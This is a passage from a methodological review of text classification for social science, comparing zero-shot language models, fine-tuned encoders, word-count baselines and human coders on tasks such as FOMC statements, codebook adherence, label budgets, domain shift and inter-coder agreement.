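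### When a constant guess beats GPT-5

Much stronger models did even worse on two tasks about the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. For *OP-FED* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025), three economics students labelled 1,044 sentences from the committee's transcripts. They judged whether each sentence expresses an opinion, whether the opinion concerns monetary policy, and whether the speaker wants to tighten policy. For the last two judgements, they also recorded whether they had needed the surrounding text. "I would go with 'B' also", for instance, is impossible to interpret without that context.

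The zero-shot models were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The word-count model was a logistic regression trained on three quarters of the labelled sentences at a time. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task (number of sentences) | Commonest answer | Word counts | Zero-shot models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion or not (1,042) | 52 | 61 | 72–80 |
| About monetary policy or not (485) | 56 | 60 | 73–76 |
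| Context needed to tell if it is about policy (242) | 59 | 80 | 24–47 |
| Stance on tightening, three labels (159) | 59 | 31 | 29–61 |
| Context needed to tell the stance (162) | 85 | 73 | 15–29 |

On both tasks about missing context, every zero-shot model scored below both the word-count model and a constant guess. Models may be bad at detecting when they lack information. Alternatively, the ordinary meaning of "needing context" may be too imprecise to use in a prompt, since it depends on how much the students already knew about the committee.

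But the scores on the first context task are too low for either explanation. With two labels split 59 to 41, a model that ignores the text scores between 41% and 59%, depending on how often it gives each answer. GPT-5 scored 28%, GPT-5 nano 33% and Claude Opus 24%, so their answers must tend to be the opposite of the gold labels, as happened on Bucher and Martini's German anger task. Reversing Claude's answers would give 76%, close to the word-count model's 80%. Either the label codes were swapped during scoring, or the models took the question the wrong way round. On the other context task, DeepSeek's 15% is exactly the score for always giving the rarer answer.

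These two results are thus weak evidence that strong models can't do the task, but a good reason to run the baselines. Without a baseline, a researcher might take a score of 28% as evidence that the task is hard. Knowing that always guessing the same label scores 59% gives them reason to look for a bug.

The word-count model's 80% is more convincing, because it came from only about 180 training sentences. A sentence's subject is probably plain if it contains "funds rate", but not if it consists of "that", "also" and "fine". On stance, where the direction of an opinion matters, the same method scored 31%, far below what always guessing the same label would score. Word counts also clearly lost at recognising opinions.

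### Categories that explain themselves

The tasks on which prompting wins tend to have familiar labels. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, compared zero-shot GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, with trained classifiers on four tasks in eight languages. Their logistic regression did not use word counts. It used vectors from a multilingual encoder of 305 million parameters, whose weights stayed fixed. These are mean accuracies over the eight languages, in percent:

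| Task | Labels | Training texts per language | Zero-shot GPT-4 | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 1,839 | 66 | 62 | 56 |
| Topics of Bible verses | 6 | 860 | 52 | 54 | 64 |
| Domain of a voice command | 18 | 12,000 | 63 | 75 | 89 |
| Intent of a voice command | 60 | 12,000 | 66 | 82 | 85 |

GPT-4 won on sentiment and lost on the rest. Its two-point loss to logistic regression on Bible verses is close to a tie, since there were 111 test verses per language and GPT-4 was ahead in three of the eight languages. It clearly lost to fine-tuned BERT on the same task. BERT's average on sentiment was weak partly because it scored 33% on Hindi, the same as guessing.

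Vajjala and Shimangaud suggest that the number of categories is part of the explanation, because the trained classifiers' advantage grew as the number rose. The last two rows complicate this, since they use the same voice commands sorted first into 18 broad domains and then into 60 specific intents. BERT scored four points higher with the 18 domains, as expected with fewer categories, but GPT-4 scored three points lower. A plausible reason is that the name of a specific intent makes clear which commands belong to it, while the borders between broad domains depend on a designer's choices, which can be learned only from labelled examples.

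*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found a similar division. Most zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but the encoder beat most of them on genre and topic, whose categories follow specific guidelines. Some zero-shot models kept up with the encoder on every task, so guideline-based categories are only a warning that a zero-shot model may do worse.

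Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, come closer to isolating what the labels add, because the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the texts in both conditions. In one condition, the model chooses the category directly. In the other, it answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether the text contains sports terminology, and a logistic regression trained on 400 labelled texts predicts the category from the answers. The model also writes the questions and revises them after seeing which training texts the regression misclassified.

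| Accuracy, % | TF-IDF | Claude chooses the category | Claude answers, labels set the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 labels) | 80.0 | 89.7 | 81.3 |
| Emotions in online comments (7) | 31.3 | 38.7 | 41.0 |
| Credit risk (2) | 62.3 | 50.7 | 69.0 |

The news labels are World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, which Claude could apply well without labelled examples. Reducing each article to ten yes-or-no answers lost information, and word counts were also well behind with only 400 training texts. Labelled examples did help on credit risk, where the texts are credit reports written out as sentences. Claude alone called 77 to 85% of the applicants risky, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Using labels to weight its yes-or-no answers raised accuracy to 69%. Each test used only 100 texts, repeated on three splits, so the emotion scores are too close to separate, but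 the differences on news and credit risk are large enough to take seriously.

### Do models read the codebook?

Putting the whole codebook in the prompt solves the problem of bare names only if the model applies the codebook's definitions. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest event, but CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, explicitly excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. A model that classifies by the everyday meaning of "protest" will label such a rally the same way under both codebooks, so it will be wrong under one of them.

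Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, devised tests for this. They used codebooks for protests in the United States (8 categories), political violence in Pakistan (12) and party manifestos (142), and open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the tests compare what a model does with a definition and what it does with a name:

- Generic labels: replace each category name with a code such as LABEL_1 and keep the definitions. A model that relies on the definitions should score the same as before.
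- Swapped labels: shuffle the names, so that the definition of a riot might stand under ASSASSINATION. The correct answer is then the name attached to the matching definition.
- Exclusion: add a note that the category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant, and add a sentence about elephants to the text. Each change also occurs without the other, and the model passes only if it answers correctly in all four combinations.

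Halterman and Keith ran these tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-8B with the Pakistani data. Both models did worse with generic and swapped labels, and both did poorly on the exclusion test. They did well when given the exact text of a definition and asked for its label, so they could find the definitions, but they didn't rely on them enough when classifying.

Individual errors fit this account. Mistral labelled a sentence in favour of more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It labelled an article as a rally because the first sentence contained the word "rally", but the definitions made it a demonstration. In one comparison of stripped-down codebooks, removing the definitions and leaving only the label names raised the score.

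Better writing helped on two of the three codebooks. Halterman and Keith reorganised each one into definitions, clarifications and, where available, examples, which raised Mistral's F1 from 0.51 to 0.65 on the US protests and from 0.44 to 0.53 on Pakistan. On the manifestos it made no real difference. They then fine-tuned the same model with the codebook in its prompt:

| Codebook | Training texts | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
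|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan | 20,978 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| US protests | 4,710 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 8,081 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

These are F1 scores weighted by category size. The model and the instructions are the same in both columns, so the 29-point gain on the Pakistani reports comes from the labelled examples. On the US protests, fine-tuning added only half as much as rewriting the codebook had. Halterman and Keith suspect this gain was smaller because the articles are longer, with a median of 437 words against 28 for the Pakistani reports.

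All these findings concern 2024 models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Larger 2026 models probably follow definitions more faithfully. A researcher can check this with the swapped-label test, which takes little more than a second run over texts that already have gold labels. A high score on a familiar category would not show it, because the category's everyday meaning usually agrees with the codebook.

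### How many labels it takes

*Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research* (Wang, Qu and Ye, 2024) compares RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on 200, 500 and 1,000 labelled texts, with GPT-4o, given zero, one or two examples per category. The table gives accuracies in percent and the number of labelled texts at which RoBERTa-large overtook GPT-4o.

| Task (categories) | GPT-4o | RoBERTa overtakes |
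|---|---|---|
| Tone of economic news (2) | 70.2 zero-shot | by 200 labels (71.1), though barely |
| Party manifestos (8) | 48.8 at best | by 200 labels (53.9) |
| New Zealand parliamentary speeches (8) | about 42 at best | by 500 labels (57.6) |
| Covid-19 policy measures (20) | 65.8 | between 500 (65.7) and 1,000 (71.3) |
| State of the Union speeches (22) | 50.9 zero-shot, 59.0 with examples | zero-shot between 200 and 500 labels; with examples, not clearly by 1,000 |

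On the economic news, GPT-4o with two examples per category matched RoBERTa trained on 1,000 labels. On the two tasks with eight categories, adding examples to the prompt helped little or not at all, while the encoder kept improving with more training labels. The crossover points are approximate, because the test sets have only 300 to 382 texts and the margin of error is about five points. They also somewhat favour the encoder, because Wang and colleagues chose its learning rate using 300 further labelled texts, which a researcher with only 200 labels in total would not have.

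The number of categories matters because the labelled examples are divided among them. Among 200 State of the Union texts, the rarest topics have only a couple of examples each, about as many as the longest prompt contained.

Iqbal and colleagues traced similar curves in 2026 for DeBERTa against zero-shot Jev, the commercial decision model. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 labels to overtake Jev on hate speech. It needed 2,500 to 5,000 on a set of voice-assistant requests with 64 intents, and on another with 150 intents it never clearly overtook Jev, even with the full training set. The first two crossovers are similar when counted per category, at roughly 30 to 80 labels for hate speech, which has three categories, and 40 to 80 for the 64 intents. The manifestos and Covid-19 tasks crossed over at about 25 to 50 per category or sooner. A few dozen labels per category is therefore a reasonable first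 guess, though the 150-intent set shows that it can fail.

Two features of the Iqbal study affect its results in opposite ways. When classifying intents, each system chose among at most 22 related options, which was easier than choosing from the full list. But Jev is less accurate than the best chat models, so an encoder would need more labels to outperform them.

A decoder can learn from the same labels, often faster. Iqbal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with a variant of LoRA. It overtook Jev on all five datasets with at most 2,500 labels, and on two of them with at most 100. On the dataset with 150 intents, the lead was marginal and disappeared when they chose the model using only the labels in the budget.

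Special training methods can further reduce the number of labelled examples an encoder needs. Vajjala and Shimangaud tried FastFit, which trains an encoder by pulling texts with the same label together and pushing others apart. With ten examples per category, it averaged 58% on the Bible topics and 72% on the voice-command domains, against 52% and 63% for zero-shot GPT-4. It tied with GPT-4 on the 60 intents and trailed it by 16 points on sentiment. For the six Bible topics, ten examples per category means labelling 60 verses, which takes less than an hour.

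### Do the lessons carry over to other texts?

The trained classifiers arguably have an unfair advantage in all these tests, because the training and test texts come from the same source. A classifier can learn that a certain template always belongs to Hardware, or that the annotators consistently mislabelled one kind of text. Learning these patterns improves its score on the test set but doesn't help elsewhere. Errors in the gold labels also count against a prompted model that classifies the text correctly. When Halterman and Keith read samples of Mistral's output, they judged the gold label wrong in 4 to 10% of cases.

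The Polish safety classifier Baszta shows how large the drop can be. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained HerBERT, a Polish encoder, to detect hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and trained a TF-IDF classifier for comparison. They tested both on held-out texts from the same sources and on *Gadzi Język*, a separate set of 520 prompts meant to get a chatbot to produce harmful material.

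| Macro-F1 | Same sources | *Gadzi Język* |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| Fine-tuned HerBERT | 0.911 | 0.496 |

The word-count classifier scored within about four points of the encoder on familiar texts, so most of that task depends on vocabulary. Both classifiers lost around 40 points on the new prompts, which means the problem isn't limited to word counts. Most of the training texts were statements, whereas the new prompts are commands such as "write how…" and "give a method…".

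Part of the drop is an artefact of this test set. Crime applies to 97% of the prompts and vulgarity to only a handful, so a few texts can move macro-F1 by several points. Another part arises because HerBERT's probabilities had become too low to pass the old thresholds, although it still tended to give harmful prompts higher probabilities than harmless ones in each category. New thresholds, fitted on a third of the outside prompts, brought macro-F1 on the rest to about 0.70. However, *Gadzi Język* contains almost no safe text, and with the new thresholds the classifier flagged every safe text as crime, which made them useless in practice.

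The test set drawn from the same sources as the training data was also a bad guide for choosing a model. When Górski and colleagues classified from the average of the token vectors instead of the marker's vector, macro-F1 rose by 0.3 points on that test set but fell by 9 points on *Gadzi Język*.

This does not show that prompting would have done better, because Baszta did not test a general chat model on the same five categories. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders directly with zero-shot systems. They used ten social-media datasets in five languages, with texts labelled as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on each dataset separately, then tested every encoder on its own dataset and on the others. The zero-shot systems were Jev, OpenAI's decision model, GPT-6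 Luna and two smaller models.

The three best zero-shot systems averaged about one point of macro-F1 below an encoder trained on the dataset in question, but scored 8 to 15 points above encoders trained on one of the other datasets. These figures imply that an encoder loses roughly 9 to 16 points when tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

This is the best evidence for the objection, but the test suits prompting in two ways. Joy and anger are among the most self-explanatory categories, and Piccolo and colleagues dropped texts with more than one of the four emotions, which removed many borderline cases. The transferred encoders were also at a disadvantage because each had its final training on a single dataset, often in a different language from the test. A public emotion model trained on broader data, used without further training, trailed the zero-shot systems by only about 6 points.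 For one of the two encoders, the statistics do not support extending the result to new datasets.

The average difference was one point, but on single datasets either approach won by up to 22 points. The results from all ten test sets do not rule out an average lead of 4 to 5 points for the encoders. Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments and the largest of the ten datasets.

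A change in category frequencies alone seems to do less harm than a change in the texts. Iqbal and colleagues resampled their test sets to make some categories more common and others rarer, without changing the wording within each category. This should hurt a classifier that has learned the old frequencies, but the calibration error of the fine-tuned DeBERTa grew no more than that of zero-shot Jev. On one of the five datasets, Jev's error grew significantly more, by 1.7 points. Averaged over 2,000 such shifts, the two differed by at most a point.

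How much labels help a social scientist depends a lot on where they come from. If she hand-codes a random sample of the corpus she is studying and trains on it, there is little of this shift and the labels give a real advantage. A borrowed classifier trained on another country's parliament, or on tweets from ten years ago, has the same problem as the transferred encoders, and on present evidence a good prompt is safer.

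## Why studies of ChatGPT against human annotators disagree

Some studies that compared ChatGPT with human annotators found it more accurate, and others found it too unreliable to use. Most of their results are compatible, because the studies tested different models, compared them with different people, and made their gold labels in different ways.

### Five studies side by side

In the best-known favourable result, Gilardi and colleagues found ChatGPT about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) had GPT-4 guess a politician's party from a single tweet, and GPT-4 did better than political scientists and a fine-tuned encoder.

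Other studies reported less favorable results. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, labelled tweets by American news outlets and found that a small fine-tuned encoder generally beat every chat model. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, repeated 27 annotation tasks from social science articles with GPT-4 and found that its scores ranged from nearly perfect to nearly useless. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses*, classified people's reasons for taking part in a survey and found that only a fine-tuned model did well enough.

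| Study | Task (number of labels) | Texts | Source of gold labels | Compared with | Model | Metric and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues | Relevance, stance, topic, framing (2 to 14) | 6,183 tweets and news articles | Trained students, only where two agreed | Crowd workers | GPT-3.5 | Accuracy: about 25 points above crowd workers |
| Törnberg | Politician's party (2) | 500 US tweets, and 200 to 500 from each of ten other countries | The politician's actual party | Crowd workers, experts, BERT, word counts | GPT-4 | Accuracy, US: GPT-4 93.4%, experts 86.0%, crowd 85.4%, BERT 80.8%, word counts 79.2% |
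| Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues | Political or not; mentions an "exemplar" or not (2 each) | 1,000 news tweets per task, 200 of them for the chat models | Three research assistants, with an expert settling disputes | DistilBERT and a classifier on older word vectors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, open models | Accuracy and F1: DistilBERT best on both tasks, GPT-4 level with it on "political" |
| Pangakis and colleagues | 27 yes-or-no tasks | Just over 200,000 texts from 11 datasets | The original studies' annotators | No other annotator | GPT-4 | Accuracy: median 0.85. F1: median 0.71, range 0.06 to 0.97 |
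| von der Heyde and colleagues | Reason for joining a survey (22) | 5,072 German answers | Two survey researchers, with a senior expert settling disputes | The same model after fine-tuning; an earlier trained classifier | GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Mistral NeMo | Macro-F1, GPT-4o: 0.71 at best with prompting, 0.87 fine-tuned |

"Better than crowd workers", "as good as experts" and "better than a trained classifier" are different claims, and only Törnberg tested all three. Gilardi and colleagues tested only the first. They chose sample sizes large enough to train a classifier but did not compare ChatGPT with one. GPT-3.5 could have beaten the crowd workers by 25 points and still lost to an encoder trained on the students' labels. It did lose to trained encoders on most of the tasks that Ziems and colleagues tested in the same year.

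The source of the gold labels also limits what a study can show. If experts make the labels, the experts are right by definition and no model can beat them. For example, in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) had experts label 210 Spanish news articles for features such as whether an article criticised a town's government. Four chat models reproduced these labels better than paid university students did, even when the comparison included only the more competent students. This doesn't show that the models matched the experts, and the study didn't include a trained classifier.

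Törnberg could rank GPT-4 above experts because his gold label was a fact about the tweet's author rather than someone's reading of the tweet. Guessing that fact from the text is a different skill from applying a codebook.

### How good were the crowd workers?

Gilardi and colleagues hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with "Master" status and approval rates above 90%. Two workers labelled each text, and the researchers scored their answers individually. The two workers agreed only 56% of the time, so they were a weak baseline for judging ChatGPT.

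Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, objected to the study in *Beware the Hype* (April 2023), soon after the first draft appeared. It complained that the draft covered only tweets and had not been peer reviewed, and that ChatGPT itself depends on human annotators. It also argued that people who post tasks often blame "low skill" workers for faults in their own task design, and that such studies present workers as costs to cut. The version that Gilardi and colleagues published in a journal that July also covers news articles, which answers part of the criticism, but the complaint about task design still applies.

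He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a better-run annotation task in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They criticised earlier comparisons for relying on Master status, which earlier research had found ineffective, and for leaving out routine steps such as removing careless workers and combining several answers. Their 415 workers first had to pass a qualification task. The researchers then posted the material in batches, checked a sample after each batch and excluded people who did poorly.

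Crowd workers and GPT-4 sorted 3,177 fragments of scientific abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding or other. All the abstracts dated from 2022 or later, after the cut-off of GPT-4's training data. Crowd workers labelled each fragment 20 times on each of two page designs, and the researchers tried eight ways of combining the labels. The best of the 16 results was 81.5% accurate, against 83.6% for GPT-4, even though choosing the best result slightly overstates the crowd's accuracy. But adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's raised accuracy to as much as 87.5%, because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other four categories.

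A two-point gap is much smaller than a 25-point one, but the model and task also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the original gap came from task design. Törnberg's data show the effect of one design choice, which is whether to combine workers' answers. A single crowd worker guessed the party correctly 80.4% of the time on average, while the most common answer among ten workers was correct 85.4% of the time.

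Taking a majority vote would have improved accuracy far more if the workers had made unrelated mistakes. If ten independent workers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. These workers must often have been wrong about the same tweets.

### Knowing politics and knowing the codebook

Törnberg and Kristensen-McLachlan et al. each compared GPT-4 with a fine-tuned encoder on political tweets and got opposite results, probably because one task depends on knowledge of the world and the other on knowledge of a research team's definitions.

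In one of Törnberg's examples, a politician's tweet praises an unnamed friend, neighbour and mother who may soon join the highest court. GPT-4 correctly classified the politician as a Republican, and its explanation, when prompted for one, named Amy Coney Barrett, whom Donald Trump had nominated to the Supreme Court in 2020. BERT misclassified the tweet. It was released in 2018, so it could only have learned about the nomination from the tweets Törnberg trained it on. Those were 10,000 tweets per country from the whole period the database covers, while the test tweets came from the two months before an election, when new events matter most.

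Törnberg's test also gives trained classifiers no credit for learning coders' mistakes, because a politician's party doesn't depend on a coder.

GPT-4's score may partly reflect memorisation, though, because the tweets and their authors' parties were public before its training data ended. Törnberg notes that a significant share of the tweets, such as birthday wishes to staff, are nearly impossible to classify. If GPT-4 were guessing on such tweets, it would be right half the time, so with an overall accuracy of 93.4%, they could make up at most 13% of the total. Either few tweets were that uninformative, or GPT-4 recognised some of them. Törnberg also ran a version of the test on randomly selected users, whose party is not public, to check that the result held for them too.

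The comparison is less informative about encoders for tweets from outside the United States, because the only version of BERT that Törnberg names is an English one, which is a poor choice for Polish or Turkish tweets.

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues asked models to find "exemplars", a term few people outside communication research would know. An exemplar is a person a news item mentions in connection with its story, whether the story affects them or they only comment on it. When the prompt gave just the category names and no examples, GPT-4 found only about 10% of the exemplars. Prompts with a definition helped slightly, but no chat model came close to DistilBERT.

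This task wasn't hard for people who knew the definition. The research assistants' chance-corrected agreement was 0.84, which corresponds to identical labels in roughly 92% of comparisons. DistilBERT was trained on hundreds of their labels.

The codebook also contained a rule that the models may never have been given. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues explain in their supplement that the coders marked international news as non-political because the project was about American politics, so a tweet about an Israeli politician's election is "non-political". The zero-shot prompt printed in the supplement defines political content as anything that mentions an election or a candidate, without this exception. A model that followed the prompt would get such tweets wrong, while an encoder trained on the coders' labels could learn the exception.

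Trained classifiers are not always better, either. The one that used older word vectors did notably worse than DistilBERT on political content. The chat models were tested on only 200 tweets, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

The German survey answers show the same effect of unwritten conventions. The human coders had a "no reason" category, which included "don't know" and fillers such as "???". GPT-4o returned no usable label for more than 60% of these answers, apparently because it treated them as missing. Fine-tuning on 4,048 labelled answers fixed most of this and brought the overall distribution of categories into line with the human one. The best prompted model reached a median F1 of 0.72 across categories, below the 0.83 of a support vector machine that other researchers had trained on the same survey. The fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 0.88.

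Pangakis and colleagues did not compare GPT-4 with a competing annotator, so their results cannot show whether it was better or worse than the alternatives. They do show that GPT-4's success on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Its F1 was 0.81 on one task and 0.26 on another, though both used the same collection of congressional speeches on immigration. On nine of the 27 tasks, its precision, recall or both were below 0.5. Its accuracy was still at least 67% on every task, because in many tasks most texts did not belong to the category.

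### What a score means when coders disagree

In an invented example, two trained coders sort 1,000 texts into two categories and agree on 800. If every disagreement is a slip, and each coder slips independently on a share *e* of the texts, then

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.80, which gives *e* ≈ 0.11.

A flawless model would match either coder on only 89% of the texts, because the coder is wrong about the rest. A model as accurate as the coders would match them on 80%. A score of 80% is therefore as good as a trained person's, even though it looks mediocre. A score of 95% should raise suspicion, because a model can only reach it by repeating some of the coder's mistakes.

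The other possibility is that the 200 disputed texts are ambiguous. They then have no correct label, and a model's score on them depends on how often its labels match the coder's subjective choices.

Researchers handle disputed texts differently, which changes the model's score. Suppose coders dispute 200 of 1,000 texts, and a model gets 90% of the other 800 right. On a disputed text, any answer matches one coder and contradicts the other, so the model's accuracy on these texts averages 50% across the two coders. If the researchers keep all 1,000 texts and use one coder's labels, the model averages 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. If they drop the disputed texts, it scores 90%.

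Gilardi and colleagues dropped the texts on which their trained students disagreed. The students agreed on 79% of labels on average, so the accuracy figures leave out about a fifth of the material. The comparison with crowd workers is still fair, because ChatGPT and the crowd workers were scored on the same texts. But ChatGPT's accuracy at judging relevance, which ranged from 59% to 83% across the four datasets, applies only to texts the students agreed on. The 59% is a poor result for a two-way choice, and disagreement between the students cannot explain it. Gilardi and colleagues attributed it to a lack of examples in the prompt, since ChatGPT kept misjudging tweets about the suspension of particular users.

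Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, filtered much more strictly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated posts about academic research, and a post received a gold label only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all assigned it the same category. Haman then checked the labels himself. The best low-cost models matched 97 to 99% of them. This is good evidence that low-cost models can match expensive ones on clear cases, and Haman limits the conclusion to those. The result tells us little about how often a model would agree with a team of human coders on an ordinary sample. Some posts were still difficult after filtering, and a small Llama model got only 4% of the hard sarcastic ones right.

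Sometimes the gold label is wrong. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts re-examined texts where language models disagreed with the original labels on whether a statement is supported by its source. They found a considerable number of label errors in every dataset. In one dataset of summaries, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the labels, but an estimated 16.9% of all labels were wrong, so annotators' mistakes accounted for a large part of the models' apparent error.

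Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, suggest measuring the human ceiling directly. Two further people, who had no part in making the gold labels, label a small sample with the model's instructions. If these people have an error rate *h* and the model has an error rate *m*, the method attributes this much of the model's error to the task itself:

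task's share of the error = *m* × *h* / (*h* + *m*)

If people and the model both have error rates of 20%, the formula attributes 10 points to the task and the other 10 to the model. Collecting the extra labels is a good idea, but the formula is a convention. It uses only the two rates and ignores whether people and the model made errors on the same texts. Such overlap would be better evidence that the texts caused the errors.

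### Giving the same answer twice

Gilardi and colleagues also reported that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a lower one, compared with 79% for two trained students. The ChatGPT figures measure how consistently one model repeats its labels, while the students' figure can reflect differences in how two people read the codebook. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since a program that labels every tweet "irrelevant" would be perfectly consistent. In the study's data, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.36.

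The German survey study shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate. Mistral NeMo gave identical labels in both runs but was far less accurate than GPT-4o, which scored 0.99 for consistency (1 is perfect) and had a macro-F1 of about 0.7.

GPT-4's labels are more likely to be wrong on texts it labels inconsistently. Pangakis and colleagues had it label every text at least seven times, with some randomness in its answers. On 85% of the texts, all the answers were the same, and accuracy on these texts was 19.4 points higher than on the others. With an overall accuracy of about 85%, this implies roughly 88% for the consistent texts and 69% for the rest. Checking only the inconsistent texts, 15% of the total, would therefore find about a third of the errors. The other two thirds would remain because the consistent group is so much larger.

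### The same codebook for people and models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used no gold labels in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no concept, such as whether a text is about taxes, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 random texts per study. They used GPT-5.5 to help reconstruct a codebook from each article's description. Then 13 language models and three people applied the same codebooks to the same texts. The models' release dates ranged from May 2024 (Mistral 7B) to April 2026 (GPT-5.5).

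The three people were the authors, PhD students with training in political science. They did no practice coding for these tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked.

Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does but can handle more than two coders. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The three people agreed very well on some concepts and not at all on others:

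| Concept | Identical labels, average of the three pairs | α |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 99% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88% | 0.73 |
| Commercial issues | 90% | 0.37 |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 70% | 0.22 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53% | −0.02 |

Commercial issues have a low alpha despite 90% agreement because few texts are about them, which makes chance agreement high.

Nakamura and colleagues split the studies into the seven with higher human agreement and the seven with lower agreement. They then compared each model with each person:

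| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person with person, α | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Model with person, α (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Model matches a person when the other two people agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches a person when the other two people disagree | 66% | 65% |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and slightly more often in the harder studies. This can happen if a model usually gives the most common reading. The flawless model above, for example, matched each coder on 89% of the texts, while the coders matched each other on 80%.

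The last two rows help explain why people and models disagree. If people's disagreements were random slips, a model would match the third person equally often whether or not the other two agreed. Instead, its agreement with the third person fell by 16 to 23 points when the other two disagreed, so the same texts must be difficult for both people and models. The models also disagreed with each other about three times as much on the texts that people disagreed on.

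To check whether these texts are difficult only for non-specialists, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists for two of the studies, on climate security and fiscal policy. The specialists gave identical labels 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% where the models disagreed most. The PhD students' figures were the same. The test covered just 20 texts per study, but it suggests that expert knowledge does not settle the disputed cases.

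Better coding rules may settle some disagreements. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a study of Cold War documents, adding sharper definitions and instructions for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. The human improvement may have come partly from the coders having written the new rules and already read the texts, advantages the models did not have. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

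Another 165 people, recruited online, each labelled 20 texts from one of the tasks. These crowd workers agreed with the three PhD students much less than the models did, which supports the ranking Gilardi and colleagues reported three years earlier. Even on the texts that were easiest for the PhD students, two crowd workers gave the same label only 60% of the time.

Disagreement between models was also a better sign of an ambiguous text than changes in a single model's answers. Over ten runs with added randomness, GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts people disagreed on and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on only 2% of the disputed texts and 1% of the others, so repeated runs of Gemma would have missed nearly all the disputed texts.

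"Observational equivalence" is a strong name for these results. Some models in the easier group scored well below the human level, at 0.47 against 0.61. The human level was also low, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, because the coders had no practice on the tasks. Trained research assistants in the study by Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues reached 0.84 and 0.86, although on different tasks. Nakamura and colleagues partly addressed this concern by repeating the test with detailed codebooks from earlier projects. On the two projects where they could compare themselves with several original coders, they agreed with each other about as well as those coders had. The study supports the claim that a recent model can replace a careful newcomer who has read the codebook, but it does not compare models with a practised coding team.

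### Can ambiguous texts explain the encoder's lead?

Nakamura and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned encoder, which could still do better than a prompted model that matches human newcomers. Newcomers and prompted models both have to work from the written rules, but an encoder is trained on the research team's past decisions, including those on cases the rules leave open.

Nakamura and colleagues tested language models and three PhD students on the Pakistani reports on political violence that Halterman and Keith had used to test smaller models. They used the detailed codebook and compared all the answers with the original labels. The models agreed with those labels more closely than the students did. GPT-5.5 reached an alpha of 0.64 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.67, while the students averaged 0.46. But fine-tuning on the same labels had raised Mistral 7B's F1 by 29 points, so the labels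 probably reflect a lot that the codebook leaves out. F1 and alpha are different scales, so these results can't show whether the fine-tuned model would beat GPT-5.5.

Random errors in the gold labels cannot explain an encoder's lead, because they lower the scores of both the encoder and the prompted model. Ambiguous texts can explain it only if the team labeled them in a consistent way that the encoder learned. The encoder may have learned part of the project's definition, for example that foreign elections count as non-political because the project is about the United States. But if it learned one tired coder's habit of marking every long tweet as political, its higher score is misleading. New labels from a coder who knows the project but did not label the training texts would help to distinguish these cases.

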